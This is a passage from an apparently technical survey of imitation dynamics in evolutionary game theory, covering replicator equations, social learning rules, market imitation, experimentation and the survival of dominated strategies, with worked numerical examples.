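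The "imitate the better realization" rule can also preserve a strategy that the replicator equation would eliminate. In one of Loginov's games, the first strategy pays 4 against the third and 1 otherwise, the third pays 1 against itself and 4 otherwise, and the second pays a fixed amount, say 2. Splitting time equally between the first and third strategies would average 2.5 whatever others did, which is more than the second strategy pays, so the second dies out under the replicator equation. Under "imitate the better realization", the population moves to a state where half use the third strategy. Users of the first and third strategies then get 4 half the time and 1 otherwise, so the second strategy wins as many comparisons as it loses and survives.

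### Shocks that everyone shares

Mertikopoulos and Viossat add aggregate shocks to the replicator equation. Their version describes people who copy in proportion to the other person's payoff, and also people who use pairwise proportional imitation. With two strategies, it becomes

dx = x(1 − x)(G dt + s dW)

Here x is the share using A, G is A's average payoff advantage, and dW is a random shock with mean zero and variance dt. The number s² is the sum of the variances of the shocks to the two strategies.

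Shocks change a small share by a percentage, so a gain followed by an equal percentage loss reduces the share overall. For example, a 20 per cent rise and a 20 per cent fall multiply it by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, a loss of 0.2² over two steps, or half that per step. In the equation, a rare strategy therefore loses s²/2 per unit of time from shocks alone, and it can reliably spread only if its payoff advantage exceeds this loss.

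This makes strict equilibria stable at any level of noise. When nearly everyone uses the equilibrium strategy, any other strategy has a lower payoff and is at a further disadvantage because it is rare. The probability that the population returns to the equilibrium can be made as close to one as desired by starting it close enough.

For the same reason, shocks can keep a dominated strategy, one that pays less than some other strategy whatever people do, from dying out. Suppose A always pays 0.1 more than B on average, and the shocks to each strategy have a variance of 0.2. Half the sum of the variances is then 0.2, which exceeds A's advantage. Solving the equation gives B an 18 per cent chance of taking over if half the population starts with each strategy, and a 60 per cent chance if only a tenth start with A. If each variance were 0.05 instead, half the sum would be less than A's advantage,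 and B would die out with probability one.

Proportional imitation is an improving rule, so A's expected share rises from 50 to 82 per cent. But each population ends with everyone using A or everyone using B, so B can still take over.

If the two strategies have the same average payoff, one of them still takes over, with probability equal to its initial share, regardless of which has the larger shocks. In Fudenberg and Harris's 1992 model, which is based on births, the strategy with larger shocks dies out by contrast. There the shocks multiply the number of offspring, so a type with very variable success usually falls behind a steadier one.

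Mertikopoulos and Viossat find that people avoid these errors if they compare the strategies' cumulative payoffs rather than their current ones. In the example, A's expected lead in total payoff grows by 0.1 per unit of time, while the standard deviation of the accumulated shocks grows only with the square root of time. Both are about 4 after 40 units, but after 4,000 units the expected lead is 400 and the standard deviation is 40. Under this rule, dominated strategies die out at any noise level, and only the game's strict equilibria attract the population.

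### Popularity in place of memory

People who don't keep such records can still learn something about the past from what others are doing, since a technology that has often done well tends to have more users. *Rules of Thumb for Social Learning* (Ellison and Fudenberg, 1993) studies people who choose between two technologies by weighing last period's payoffs against popularity.

In their simplest case, the same technology is better for everyone. The new technology's payoff exceeds the old one's by θ + ε, where θ is its average advantage and ε is a shared shock, equally likely to be anywhere from −σ to σ. A fixed fraction of people reconsider each period. They all see last period's average payoffs and choose the new technology if its lead was at least

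m(1 − 2x)

where x is its share of users and m is the weight on popularity. An unpopular technology thus has to do better than its rival by some margin, while a popular one can do somewhat worse and still win new users.

Suppose the new technology is a crop with an average advantage of 0.1, and the shock lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The new crop's lead in any season is between −0.4 and 0.6, and the old crop does better in 40 per cent of seasons. If farmers ignore popularity, everyone who reconsiders after such a season chooses the old crop. The new crop's share never settles, but it averages 60 per cent.

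With a popularity weight of 0.5, the probability that the new crop wins over the farmers who reconsider is x + 0.1, up to a maximum of 1. Once more than 90 per cent of farmers grow it, even its worst season doesn't make anyone switch away. When it is rare, it can still spread after a very good season, because the lead required is at most 0.5 and its lead sometimes reaches 0.6. The whole population therefore ends up growing the better crop.

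With a weight of 0.8, the old crop can become locked in even though it is worse. If a tenth of farmers grow the new crop, it needs a lead of 0.8 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64, but its lead never exceeds 0.6, so everyone who reconsiders chooses the old crop, even after the new one's best possible season. If a fifth of farmers reconsider each season, the new crop's share falls from 10 per cent to 8, then to 6.4, and the lead it needs keeps rising. The same happens from any starting share below 12.5 per cent. Above 75 per cent the new crop cannot lose ground, and between those levels the outcome depends on luck.

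In general, the population reliably settles on the better technology when m is between σ − θ and σ + θ. Setting m equal to σ works whichever technology is better and however large its advantage, but people need to know how large the shocks can be. Adoption can also be slow. In the example with a weight of 0.5, the new crop's expected share rises by 2 percentage points a season, so it takes about 40 seasons on average to go from 10 to 90 per cent.

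Ellison and Fudenberg also considered the case where each technology is better for some people. They concluded that simple rules that ignore older data can lead to fairly efficient choices in the long run, although people may be slow to switch when a superior technology first appears. Their popularity weight is a fixed part of the decision rule. Whether people have a general bias towards conformity is a separate question, studied in cultural evolution.

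### Hearing from a few others

People may favour popular options without meaning to, because they seldom hear about rare ones. In *Word-of-Mouth Communication and Social Learning*, Ellison and Fudenberg (1995) found that the less people communicate, the more likely they are to all make the same choice, and that everyone tends to adopt the better option when each person hears from only a few others.

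In the model, people who reconsider their choice ask N randomly chosen others about their latest experience and add their own. They choose the option with the higher average payoff among these reports. If everyone they ask uses the same option they do, they keep it.

A simplified case with only shared luck shows why sample size matters. Suppose the better option has the higher payoff in 60 per cent of rounds, and half the population reconsiders each round. When a rare option does badly, all of its users who reconsider hear about the common option and switch, so its share is halved. When it does well, its share is multiplied by 1 + N/2, because each person who reconsiders has N chances of hearing about it. Long-run growth depends on the product of these factors over many rounds, which gives the following average rates per round:

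| People each person asks | Growth of the better option when rare | Growth of the worse option when rare | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3% | −22% | Everyone uses the same option, possibly the worse one |
| 2 | +15% | −13% | Everyone uses the better option |
| 3 | +31% | −5% | Everyone uses the better option |
| 4 | +47% | +2% | Both options survive |

With larger samples, people hear about a rare option often enough to bring it back after a single good round. In the limit of very large samples, everyone who reconsiders knows which option did better last round and chooses it. This is the same as the 1993 model with no weight on popularity, and the better option's share again averages 60 per cent. People who know more about the latest round do worse in the long run than people who ask two or three others, because they keep reacting to temporary shocks.

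The best sample size depends on how often people reconsider. If only a tenth of the population does so each round, the better option takes over when each person asks one other, and both options survive when each asks two. These results also depend on people only comparing average payoffs, which isn't the best use of a larger sample.

### When people understand what popularity means

Banerjee and Fudenberg (2004), in *Word-of-mouth learning*, assume people are much more sophisticated. In each period, newcomers replace part of the population and make a permanent choice between two options. Before choosing, each newcomer asks N people what they chose and how satisfied they are, then updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, taking into account how popular each option should be by now if it were the better one. Luck differs between people, but the quality of each option is fixed.

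If newcomers ask at least two people at random and the reports contain some information about quality, everyone eventually makes the same choice. A newcomer who copied the first person they asked would expect to earn the population's average payoff. They can do better on average by also using the second person's report, as long as both options are in use. The expected average payoff therefore keeps rising until everyone makes the same choice.

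Larger samples can preserve diversity in the 1995 model but not here, because no shared shocks mislead a whole generation at once and newcomers treat an option's popularity as evidence about its quality.

Everyone ends up with the better option if newcomers know how initial popularity depended on quality, and if a sufficiently bad report can overturn their initial preference. Without that knowledge, a population may settle on the worse option. Banerjee and Fudenberg derive an upper limit on the probability of this at a resting point. The limit is 10 per cent if the wrong choice lowers the payoff by the same amount whichever option is better, and the strongest possible report changes the odds by a factor of nine.

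If each newcomer asks only one person, both options can stay in use forever. Once newcomers are confident enough that popularity reflects quality, they copy the person they ask, regardless of the payoff that person reports. The shares then stop changing, because new information about payoffs no longer affects anyone's choice.

The outcome also depends on whose experiences people hear about. If satisfied users are more likely to talk, newcomers hear about the better option more often than its share of users would suggest, which helps the population settle on it. But if every newcomer hears from equal numbers of users of each option, they can't use popularity as a guide. Some newcomers in every generation then choose the worse option, unless they can tell from the reports themselves which is better. The better option can also fail to take over completely if rare choices attract far more attention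 than common ones, as one person in black might in a crowd dressed in white. With large enough samples, though, newcomers who understand such a bias do almost as well as if they knew which option was better.

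## What changes when a copier sees several others?

People in the word-of-mouth models hear from several others, but the models fix how they use what they hear. In *Which one should I imitate?*, Schlag (1996) looks for the best way to use two observations. As in the one-observation model, people forget earlier rounds and want an improving rule, one that never lowers expected payoff.

### Using a second observation

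The obvious rule is "imitate the best", under which each person sees two others and copies the higher earner if that person did better than they did. Suppose a safe action pays 0.3 and a gamble pays 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. In a group of three with one gambler, both safe users switch if the gambler wins, and the gambler switches if the gamble loses. This gives 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 expected switches to the gamble and 0.6 to the safe action. With two gamblers, the safe user switches if either gambler wins, which has probability 0.64, and both gamblers switch if both lose, which gives 2 × 0.36 = 0.72 expected switches to the safe action. The gamble therefore spreads only until about 71 per cent of a large population use it. If the safe action pays 0.2 and the gamble wins with probability 0.3, the gamble still pays more on average, but it loses users from every starting mix.

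Schlag's preferred rule is a modified form of proportional imitation. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and a person who got u sees one person who got v and another who got w. They copy the first with probability

½ (2 − w) [v − u]₊

and the second with probability ½ (2 − v) [w − u]₊. Someone who got 0.3 and sees 0.5 and 0.9 copies the lower of the two with probability 0.11 and the higher with probability 0.45, and otherwise stays put. The published version, *Which One Should I Imitate?* (Schlag 1999), likewise concludes that people must sometimes copy the second most successful person in a sample, though always with a lower probability than the most successful.

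Under any improving rule, net switching must be proportional to each observed person's lead over the copier, with a slope that may depend only on the other observed person's payoff. Copying only the better of the two breaks this condition, because people then ignore one person's lead whenever the other's is larger. The slope can be steeper than with one observation because the probabilities of copying the two people share a total of 1. If both of the others got 1 and the copier got 0, each lead can count for only one half. If one of them got 0, the whole probability can go to copying the other. People therefore never copy someone who did worse, but they still use that person's payoff in deciding whether to switch.

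No rule is best in every situation. For example, people could use a slope of 2 when the other person's payoff is at most 0.5, and a slope of zero otherwise. They would learn faster than under Schlag's rule if all payoffs were below 0.5, but would learn nothing if all were above it. Schlag's rule is the best among rules that always do at least as well as every improving rule based on one observation.

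If everyone uses it in a large population, the share of strategy i changes in one round by

x_i (2 − F̄)(F_i − F̄)

where F̄ is the population's average payoff. With half the population gambling, the gamble gains 4.1 percentage points in a round, compared with 2.5 under one observation. The dynamic is still monotone, and differences in growth are still proportional to differences in payoff. But the speed now depends on the average payoff. It is nearly twice that of the replicator equation when people are doing badly, and nearly the same when they are doing well.

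### Matching Pennies

When two populations play each other, a speed that depends on the average payoff changes the path itself, as with the Moran process. Hofbauer and Schlag (2000), in *Sophisticated imitation in cyclic games*, study this in games such as Matching Pennies. Each player shows heads or tails, and the matcher wins if the coins agree; otherwise the mismatcher wins. At the only equilibrium, half of each population shows heads.

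Ania (2000), in *Learning by Imitation when Playing the Field*, describes the rule that they analyse. A person goes through a sample of k others one at a time, copies each with probability equal to that person's payoff, and stops after the first copy. If they get through the whole sample without copying anyone, they keep their strategy. Any one look leads to a copy with probability F̄, so a person reaches look number m with probability (1 − F̄)^(m−1), and then copies a user of i with probability x_i F_i. Adding up the looks, and subtracting the users of i who leave, gives the change in one round when a share s of the population reconsiders:

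s x_i (F_i − F̄) × [1 − (1 − F̄)^k]/F̄

With one observation, the last factor is 1, which leaves the replicator equation in rounds. With two, it is 2 − F̄, as in Schlag's equation. As the sample grows, the factor approaches 1/F̄, and Ania notes that this gives a version of the replicator equation that John Maynard Smith used.

Suppose most people on both sides show heads. The matchers are winning, and more of them switch to heads, which moves them further from an even split. The mismatchers are losing and switch to tails, which moves them closer to one. When each copier sees only one other person, these two effects cancel. The loops still widen, as in the game between males and females, but only because people revise in rounds and overshoot.

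When people see more others, the losing side adjusts faster, because its members reject most of the people they see and go on to the next. Its movement towards an even split outweighs the winners' movement away from it. Near the equilibrium, this inward pull fades faster than the overshoot, so the equilibrium is unstable, but the population ends up cycling close to it. If one person in a hundred reconsiders per round, the equation implies that the share showing heads eventually swings about 11 percentage points either side of one half when people see two others, and about 7 points when they see very many. An earlier version, *Sophisticated Imitation in Cyclic Games* (Hofbauer and Schlag 1998), concludes that if few people receive information at a time, long-run play is close to the equilibrium if and only if they see more than one other person.

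### Copying the most profitable rival

In Matching Pennies, people copy members of their own population and play against members of the other. Firms often watch the same rivals whose output affects their price, and this changes which choices spread through copying. In 1997 Vega-Redondo showed that firms end up at the competitive output, where the price just covers cost, if they choose quantities, have identical costs and copy the most profitable firm in their market while occasionally experimenting.

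Consider three firms that can each make a product for 10 a unit. The price is 100 minus their total output.

| Output of each firm | Price | Profit of each firm | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 55 | 675 | Highest joint profit |
| 22.5 | 32.5 | 506 | Nash equilibrium |
| 25 | 25 | 375 | |
| 30 | 10 | 0 | Competitive output |

Suppose all three firms start at the Nash equilibrium and one raises its output to 25. The price falls to 30, so this firm earns 500 and its rivals earn 450 each. Expanding has reduced its own profit by about 6 and each rival's by about 56, so it is now the most profitable firm in the market. The others copy it, and all three then each earn 375.

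Every firm earns the same margin on each unit, so the largest producer earns the most whenever the price is above cost. Further experiments with higher output therefore spread too, until each firm produces 30 units. If one firm tries 31, the price falls to 9 and it loses 31 while each rival loses 30. If it tries 29, it earns 29 while each rival earns 30. No firm copies either experiment. From any other shared output, a single experiment can start a move towards 30, but a move away from 30 can start only if at least two firms experiment at once. When experiments are rare, the market therefore spends nearly all its time at the competitive output.

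Schipper (2004), in *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, extends the result to other games, including shared resources and contests in which people spend money to win a prize, but the result requires identical costs. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010), in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior*, prove that with even a slight difference in costs, the market spends some of its time at every output level that the firms could have in common. For example, if one firm's unit cost is 9.9 and it cuts its output from 30 to 29.9, it earns 5.98 and its rivals earn 3, so they copy the cut. In their experiments, though, the competitive output predicted behaviour well.

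Copying in proportion to the payoff gap does not solve the problem. Ania proves that when people copy those they play against, the only improving rules are trivial ones, such as switching only after the lowest possible payoff. If people ever switched after a higher payoff, then in some game their new action would give them the lowest possible payoff.

### Choosing whom to look at

Now suppose there are many such markets, and each firm looks only at a firm in the same position in another market. If one firm raises its output from the Nash equilibrium level of 22.5 to 25, it earns 500 while the firms watching it earn 506, so they don't copy it. The same is true of any other change a single firm makes at the Nash equilibrium. If every firm makes the competitive output of 30 and one cuts back to 25, it earns 125 while firms in other markets earn nothing, so the cut spreads and output moves away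 from the competitive level. Harming a rival no longer makes a firm look successful, because the firms comparing themselves with it are in other markets, where its output doesn't affect them.

A firm elsewhere may also do well because its own rivals are holding back. For the copier, this is luck, so the case for proportional copying applies again.

People may also look mostly at strategies like their own, as in the nested replicator dynamics of Mertikopoulos and Sandholm. In a simple version, a person looks within their own group of similar strategies with probability h, and at anyone in the population otherwise. If they copy in proportion to the payoff gap, the derivation of the replicator equation works for each kind of look separately, and the mean dynamic is

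dx_i/dt = x_i [(1 − h)(F_i − F̄) + h(F_i − F̄_g)]

where F̄_g is the average payoff in the group that contains i. Suppose 30 per cent of commuters drive at seven and get 0.6, 30 per cent drive at eight and get 0.5, and 40 per cent take the train and get 0.2. The average payoff is 0.41, so under the replicator equation driving at eight grows at a rate of 9 per cent. Among drivers, however, the average is 0.55. If commuters look within their group four times in five, driving at eight instead shrinks at a rate of 2.2 per cent.

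Copying someone in the same group doesn't change the group's total share, so in the example the share of all drivers grows only a fifth as fast as it would if everyone looked at the whole population. The population settles quickly on the better departure time but slowly on the better means of transport. Its resting states are the same as under the replicator equation, as long as people sometimes look outside their group.

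How people choose from a sample can matter as much as who is in it. Suppose someone looks at five others, lists the strategies they use, and picks one from the list to consider, regardless of how many people were using it. A strategy used by half the population appears on 97 per cent of such lists. One used by a twentieth of the population appears on 23 per cent, so people consider it more than twice as often as its share would suggest. *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (2022) shows that when a strategy's rarity affects how often people copy or abandon it, a strategy can survive even though another always pays more. The proof takes a game in which the shares keep cycling, as in Rock-Paper-Scissors, and adds a duplicate of one strategy that pays slightly less.

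### Trying strategies oneself

People who can't see what others earn might try several strategies themselves. Sandholm, Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2019) study this in *Stability for Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics*. In their model, people test each strategy in a set a fixed number of times, always against new opponents, and then adopt the one with the highest total payoff. Choosing this way can lead to very different outcomes from copying.

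In the first section's Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Suppose everyone who reconsiders tests both strategies twice. When only a small share x of the population cooperates, someone testing cooperation meets a cooperator with probability about 2x and then gets 3 in total. Their two tests of defection usually give them 2 in total. New cooperators therefore appear at a rate of about 2x, while existing ones reconsider at a rate of x. Cooperation grows until it settles at about a quarter of the population, even though defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the opponent does.

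Cooperation would die out if copiers compared the same two-encounter totals. To switch, a defector must see a cooperator, which happens with probability x, and that cooperator must have met another cooperator, which happens with probability about 2x. Defectors therefore switch to cooperation at a rate of only about 2x², much too low to replace the cooperators who see a defector doing better. A few lucky encounters cannot sustain a rare strategy under imitation, because someone must also notice the lucky users.

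Sandholm and his co-authors show that even a strict equilibrium can be unstable when people test strategies in this way. More tests reduce the problem, and if people test each strategy often enough, a strategy that is best against every opponent takes over. In the example, testing each strategy four times stops cooperation from spreading when it is rare, because one lucky meeting gives cooperation a total of only 3, while defection gets 4.

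### When an opponent can exploit a copier

An opponent who recognises a copier may be able to exploit them. In *Unbeatable Imitation*, Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010) consider a two-player game that goes on for ever. The copier copies the opponent's last action only if the opponent earned strictly more. The opponent knows this, plans infinitely far ahead, never makes a mistake, and wants to beat the copier by as much as possible.

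In Rock-Paper-Scissors, the opponent can win every round by playing paper against rock, then scissors once the copier has switched to paper, and so on. Duersch and colleagues prove that an opponent can gain an unlimited advantage only in games with a similar cycle, meaning a set of actions in which each action earns less than some other action in the set when the two meet. No symmetric game with two actions has such a cycle, so in those games the opponent can come out ahead in at most one round.

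The same limit holds in the market above if it has only two firms. If the opponent makes q units and the copier makes r, the difference between their profits is

(q − r)(90 − q − r) = (90q − q²) − (90r − r²)

Whenever the opponent earns more than the copier, the copier matches the opponent's output in the next round, so the middle terms cancel when we add up the opponent's advantage over all rounds. If both firms start at 30, the Nash equilibrium with two firms, the opponent's total advantage can never exceed 225. The opponent reaches this limit by raising output to the competitive level of 45, after which the copier follows and neither firm earns anything.

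Copiers can thus be hard to beat and still do badly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an opponent who defects against a cooperating copier gains an advantage of 5 once, and from then on both get 1. The result depends on copiers keeping the same action after a tie. Suppose two firms compete on price, and the copier charges a price equal to cost and also copies after ties. The opponent can charge more, sell nothing and earn the same zero profit as the copier. Once the copier has copied the higher price, the opponent can undercut it repeatedly until the price is back at cost.

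With three firms, two opponents who work together can exploit a copier forever. In one round they make 22.5 units each while the copier makes nothing, and they earn 1,012.5 each. The copier then makes 22.5 units too, but one opponent makes 68, which pushes the price just below cost, and the other makes nothing. The idle opponent does best because it loses nothing, so the copier stops production as well, and the two opponents can start again. If they take turns making the 68 units, the opponents average about 498 each per round, slightly less than the 506 that every firm would earn at the Nash equilibrium, while the copier loses an average of nearly 6.

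## Why can copying never bring in a strategy that nobody uses?

People can copy only what they see somebody do. Under an imitation rule, a user of i switches to j at rate x_j r_ij, which is zero when nobody uses j. The replicator equation,

dx_i/dt = x_i (F_i − F̄)

has the same property, since its right-hand side is zero whenever x_i is zero, however high the payoff F_i would be. A strategy that starts with no users never gains any.

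### Rest points that are not equilibria

When everyone uses the same strategy, the population is uniform. Copying can't introduce another strategy, and the one in use earns the average payoff. Every uniform population is therefore a rest point, a state that the equation leaves unchanged. In the first section's Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperators is a rest point, although any one of them could raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. A population can even rest at a strategy that gives everyone a lower payoff than some unused strategy would.

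More generally, a population is at rest under the replicator equation whenever all the strategies in use have the same payoff. A Nash equilibrium also requires that no unused strategy would pay more. Rock-Paper-Scissors has four rest points, the three populations where everyone plays the same strategy and the equal mixture of all three strategies, but only the equal mixture is a Nash equilibrium.

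A rest point that is stable against small entries of every strategy must be a Nash equilibrium. Suppose a small group using j enters a population that is at rest. While the group is small, the average payoff hardly changes, so the group's share grows at a rate of about F_j − F̄. If j has a higher payoff than the strategies in use, the group grows and the population moves away from the rest point. A Nash equilibrium need not be stable, however. In a coordination game, the mixture at which both conventions have the same payoff is a Nash equilibrium, but a slight change in the shares moves the population towards one convention or the other.

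Suppose strategy A's payoff is always 1 higher than that of the incumbent, B. If x is A's share of the population, then dx/dt = x(1 − x). When nobody uses A, x = 0 and dx/dt = 0, so copying alone never introduces it. If A enters at a share of 0.001, the ratio of A users to B users starts at 1/999 and grows exponentially at a rate of 1. It reaches 1, with half the population using A, after ln(999), or about 6.9, time units. If A enters at a share of one in a million, this takes about 13.8 time units, only twice as long.

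In a finite population, a strategy introduced by a single user may die out. Under the Fermi rule with β = 1, a lone A user in a large population has a 63 per cent chance of taking over. Otherwise A disappears, and nobody can copy it until someone tries it again. The replicator equation leaves out this kind of loss, because in it a declining share approaches zero without reaching it, and so can recover if payoffs change.

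### Keeping every strategy available

The usual remedy is experimentation. Suppose that someone who reconsiders ignores other people with probability ε, and instead picks one of the n − 1 strategies they are not using at random. The mean dynamic becomes

dx_i/dt = (1 − ε) x_i (F_i − F̄) + ε [(1 − x_i)/(n − 1) − x_i]

This is a version of the replicator-mutator equation. An unused strategy now gains users at rate ε/(n − 1), so no uniform population is a rest point. Experimentation removes the rest points where a better strategy goes unused, but it also shifts the good ones, because people keep experimenting even when they already use the best strategy.

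The shift can be large when payoffs have little influence on copying. *Coevolutionary dynamics in large, but finite populations* (Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert, 2006) studied a Prisoner's Dilemma under the Moran process with mutation. In a population of 10,000, the most likely share of cooperators was about 14 per cent at a selection strength of 0.2, and about 47 per cent at 0.01. Without mutation, the corresponding equation leads to universal defection at either strength.

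Occasional best replies avoid this shift. Suppose that with probability ε, people compare all the strategies, including unused ones, and switch to the one that currently pays most unless their own is just as good. Nobody switches at a Nash equilibrium, and at any other state somebody finds an improvement, so the rest points are exactly the Nash equilibria. People don't need to find the very best strategy. Sandholm (2009), in *Pairwise Comparison Dynamics and Evolutionary Foundations for Nash Equilibrium*, proves the same for people who consider a strategy at random and may switch to it only if it pays more than their own. However, they must be able to judge a strategy that nobody is using. (The anthropologist Alan Rogers made a related point about culture, that copiers depend on people who learn for themselves.)

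A strategy also remains available to copy if some people never switch away from it. *Stochastic Imitative Game Dynamics with Committed Agents* (Sandholm, 2012) assumes that each strategy has at least one such committed user, perhaps someone for whom the choice is too minor to reconsider. If committed users make up a fixed share of the population, they push it away from the states where everyone uses the same strategy, and those states are no longer rest points. If there is only a fixed number of committed users, their share becomes negligible as the population grows, and those states are again rest points of the equation, although a finite population can still leave them.

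The table compares these approaches when A's payoff is 1 higher than B's and people otherwise copy in proportion to that difference. Everyone starts with B except any users committed to A.

| Source of new strategies | Time until half use A | Final share of A |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 0% |
| Experimentation in 1% of decisions | 4.7 | 99% |
| Best replies in 1% of decisions | 4.6 | 100% |
| 1% of the population committed to each strategy | 4.7 | 99% |

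### When experiments are rare

If experiments are rare enough, each new strategy either dies out or takes over a finite population before the next experiment begins, leaving the population uniform again. Fudenberg and Imhof (2006) prove in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations* that the share of time the population spends with more than one strategy in use goes to zero as the experimentation rate does. Describing long-run behaviour then only requires tracking which strategy everyone is using.

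Let μ_ij be the relative rate at which a lone user of j appears among users of i, and ρ_ij the fixation probability of that lone user. The population moves from all-i to all-j at a rate proportional to μ_ij ρ_ij. These rates define a Markov chain, a random process in which the next move depends only on the current state. The chain has one state per strategy, regardless of population size.

With two strategies, moves in each direction must balance in the long run. If π_1 and π_2 are the shares of time that the population spends at all-1 and all-2, then

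π_1 μ_12 ρ_12 = π_2 μ_21 ρ_21

and, since the two shares sum to one,

π_1 = μ_21 ρ_21/(μ_12 ρ_12 + μ_21 ρ_21)

In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma among 20 people who use the Fermi rule, with β = 0.01, a lone defector has a 19 per cent chance of taking over and a lone cooperator has a 0.36 per cent chance. If cooperators and defectors experiment equally often, everyone cooperates about 1.8 per cent of the time. If defectors experiment ten times as often as cooperators, everyone cooperates about 16 per cent of the time.

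Fudenberg and Imhof show how much experimentation rates can matter in a game with three strategies, each of which is a strict equilibrium. A population of ten following the Moran process spends 6 per cent of the time with everyone using the second strategy. If that strategy's users become a hundred times less likely to experiment, the share rises to 87 per cent. With 50 people, the same change leaves the share below 1 per cent, because the population rarely settles on the second strategy. In models of maximizers, where leaving a convention takes many simultaneous mistakes, differences in experimentation rates stop mattering once mistakes are rare enough. The copying rule also affects which convention a population uses most in the long run in a coordination game.

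The method leaves out what happens when three or more strategies are present at once, because a population that rarely experiments spends almost no time in such states. It also doesn't specify how rare these experiments, or mutations, must be. Traulsen and colleagues find that when payoffs don't affect copying, a population of N people with two strategies is nearly uniform most of the time if the mutation rate is below 1/(N + 2), and mixed most of the time if it is above. For 100 people, this threshold is just under 1 per cent, or about one mutation per round. It can be far lower when payoffs favour a mixture.

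### Why the order of limits matters

Theorists often simplify by letting experimentation become very rare and the population very large. The result can depend on which they do first. Sandholm's *Revision Protocols, Orders of Limits, and Stochastic Stability* illustrates this with a Hawk-Dove game in which Hawks get 3 − 2x and Doves get 1 + x when a share x of the population are Hawks. The equilibrium is two-thirds Hawks, and people copy someone else with probability proportional to that person's payoff.

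When 100 people each experiment in one decision out of 100,000, the population spends most of its time near the equilibrium. If the rate falls to one in ten million, the most common state is everyone being a Hawk. Chance takes a very long time to eliminate the Doves, but it then takes even longer for somebody to try Dove again.

In a larger population, chance takes far longer to eliminate the Doves. Sandholm's formulas imply that with 1,000 people, experimentation would have to fall to around one decision in 10⁵⁰ before the uniform state became as common as the mixture. The long-run prediction is therefore the mixture if the population size goes to infinity first, but a uniform population, however large, if the experimentation rate goes to zero first.

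For economic behaviour, Binmore and Samuelson prefer to take the limit of a large population before the limit of rare mutations, because people's experiments and mistakes are not vanishingly rare. The small Markov chain is then a poor guide to games with a stable mixture, unless the population is small. The chain is more plausible for genes, whose mutations can be extremely rare.

Sandholm proves that committed users remove the problem in two-strategy games, provided the rule always leaves some chance of copying the person observed. If one person always plays Dove, the others can copy Dove even when they all play Hawk, without waiting for an experiment. The population's long-run behaviour then no longer depends on the order of the limits, and the prediction is the same as when the population becomes large first. Sandholm conjectures that this also holds with three or more strategies.

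### Strategies that always pay less

Without shared payoff shocks, copying under the replicator equation eliminates any dominated strategy, as long as the strategy that always has a higher payoff has some users at the start. If A's payoff is always at least 0.1 higher than B's, the ratio of B users to A users falls exponentially at a rate of at least 0.1, so it halves about every 6.9 time units or faster. Ethan Akin proved the elimination result in 1980, and other theorists later extended it to monotone dynamics.

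Some strategies do worse than a mixture of others without doing worse than any single one, and in Loginov's game such a strategy survives. *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies* (Hofbauer and Weibull, 1996) shows that eliminating these strategies as well requires a stronger condition, convex monotonicity. Under this condition, whenever a mixture has a higher payoff than some strategy, the average growth rate of the strategies in the mixture is also higher than that strategy's growth rate. The replicator equation meets this condition because differences in growth rates equal differences in payoffs.

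Even ordinary dominated strategies can survive if people sometimes evaluate strategies for themselves. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2010), in *Survival of Dominated Strategies under Evolutionary Dynamics*, prove that this happens in some game under any dynamic with four properties:

- It changes continuously with payoffs and shares.
- Growth rates and payoffs are positively correlated whenever the population is moving.
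- It rests only at Nash equilibria.
- An unused strategy starts to grow if it is a best reply and the population is not at an equilibrium.

Pure copying lacks the last two properties, but a small amount of direct evaluation can supply them. In one of Hofbauer and Sandholm's examples, people copy proportionally nine-tenths of the time. The rest of the time, they pick any strategy from a list and switch with probability proportional to the gain. They play Rock-Paper-Scissors, with 1 for a win and −1.1 for a loss, and can also choose a twin of Scissors that always pays slightly less. The strategies' shares keep cycling, and the twin never dies out.

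Suppose first that the twin has exactly the same payoff as Scissors. Under copying alone, both grow at the same percentage rate, so the ratio between them never changes. Even a tiny penalty then eventually eliminates the twin. But people who choose from a list are as likely to consider the twin as Scissors, however few use it. The rarer strategy therefore gains more newcomers per existing user, which pulls the two shares together. In that case, a small penalty makes the twin less common but doesn't eliminate it.

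If everyone chooses from the list, the twin can survive even when its penalty isn't tiny. With 1 for a win and −2 for a loss, the twin's share repeatedly reached at least 10 per cent in Hofbauer and Sandholm's calculations when its payoff was up to 0.31 below that of Scissors, and at least 1 per cent when it was up to 0.66 below. This depends on the population continuing to cycle, so that users of Rock and Paper keep switching to the twin whenever it does better than their current strategy. If the shares settled down, it would be at a Nash equilibrium, where nobody uses the twin. The twin would also disappear if people always chose an exact best reply, because Scissors is always better. Hofbauer and Sandholm do not expect people to use strategies they know to be dominated, but in large, complicated games people may not be able to tell which ones are.

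Under pure copying, as the last section noted, a dominated strategy can survive if its rarity affects how often people copy or abandon it. In a two-strategy example from *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics*, people who meet someone using their own strategy try once more to find somebody different. They then copy with probability proportional to the other person's payoff. Users of a common strategy more often need the second try, so they are more likely than under random sampling to meet someone they might copy. If the worse strategy always pays a fraction r of what the better one pays, and r is above one half, its share settles at

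(2r − 1)/(1 + r)

A third of the population therefore still uses a strategy whose payoff is 20 per cent lower than the alternative's. This doesn't require cycling, because people keep switching in both directions.

Following the majority can have an even stronger effect. Suppose people look at three others, consider the strategy that most of them use, and again copy it with probability proportional to its payoff. If the worse strategy has a 20 per cent lower payoff but more than about 61 per cent of people use it at first, it takes over completely.

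Neither example works if people copy only those who earn more, because then nobody switches from a better strategy to a worse one. In that case a dominated strategy can survive only if payoffs keep changing, as in the cycling games above. Mertikopoulos and Viossat prove that in some of these games, close to half the population can keep using a strategy whose payoff is only slightly lower than its twin's when people favour rare strategies, and nearly all of the population can when they favour common ones.

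## Does imitation lead to the efficient convention or the safe one?

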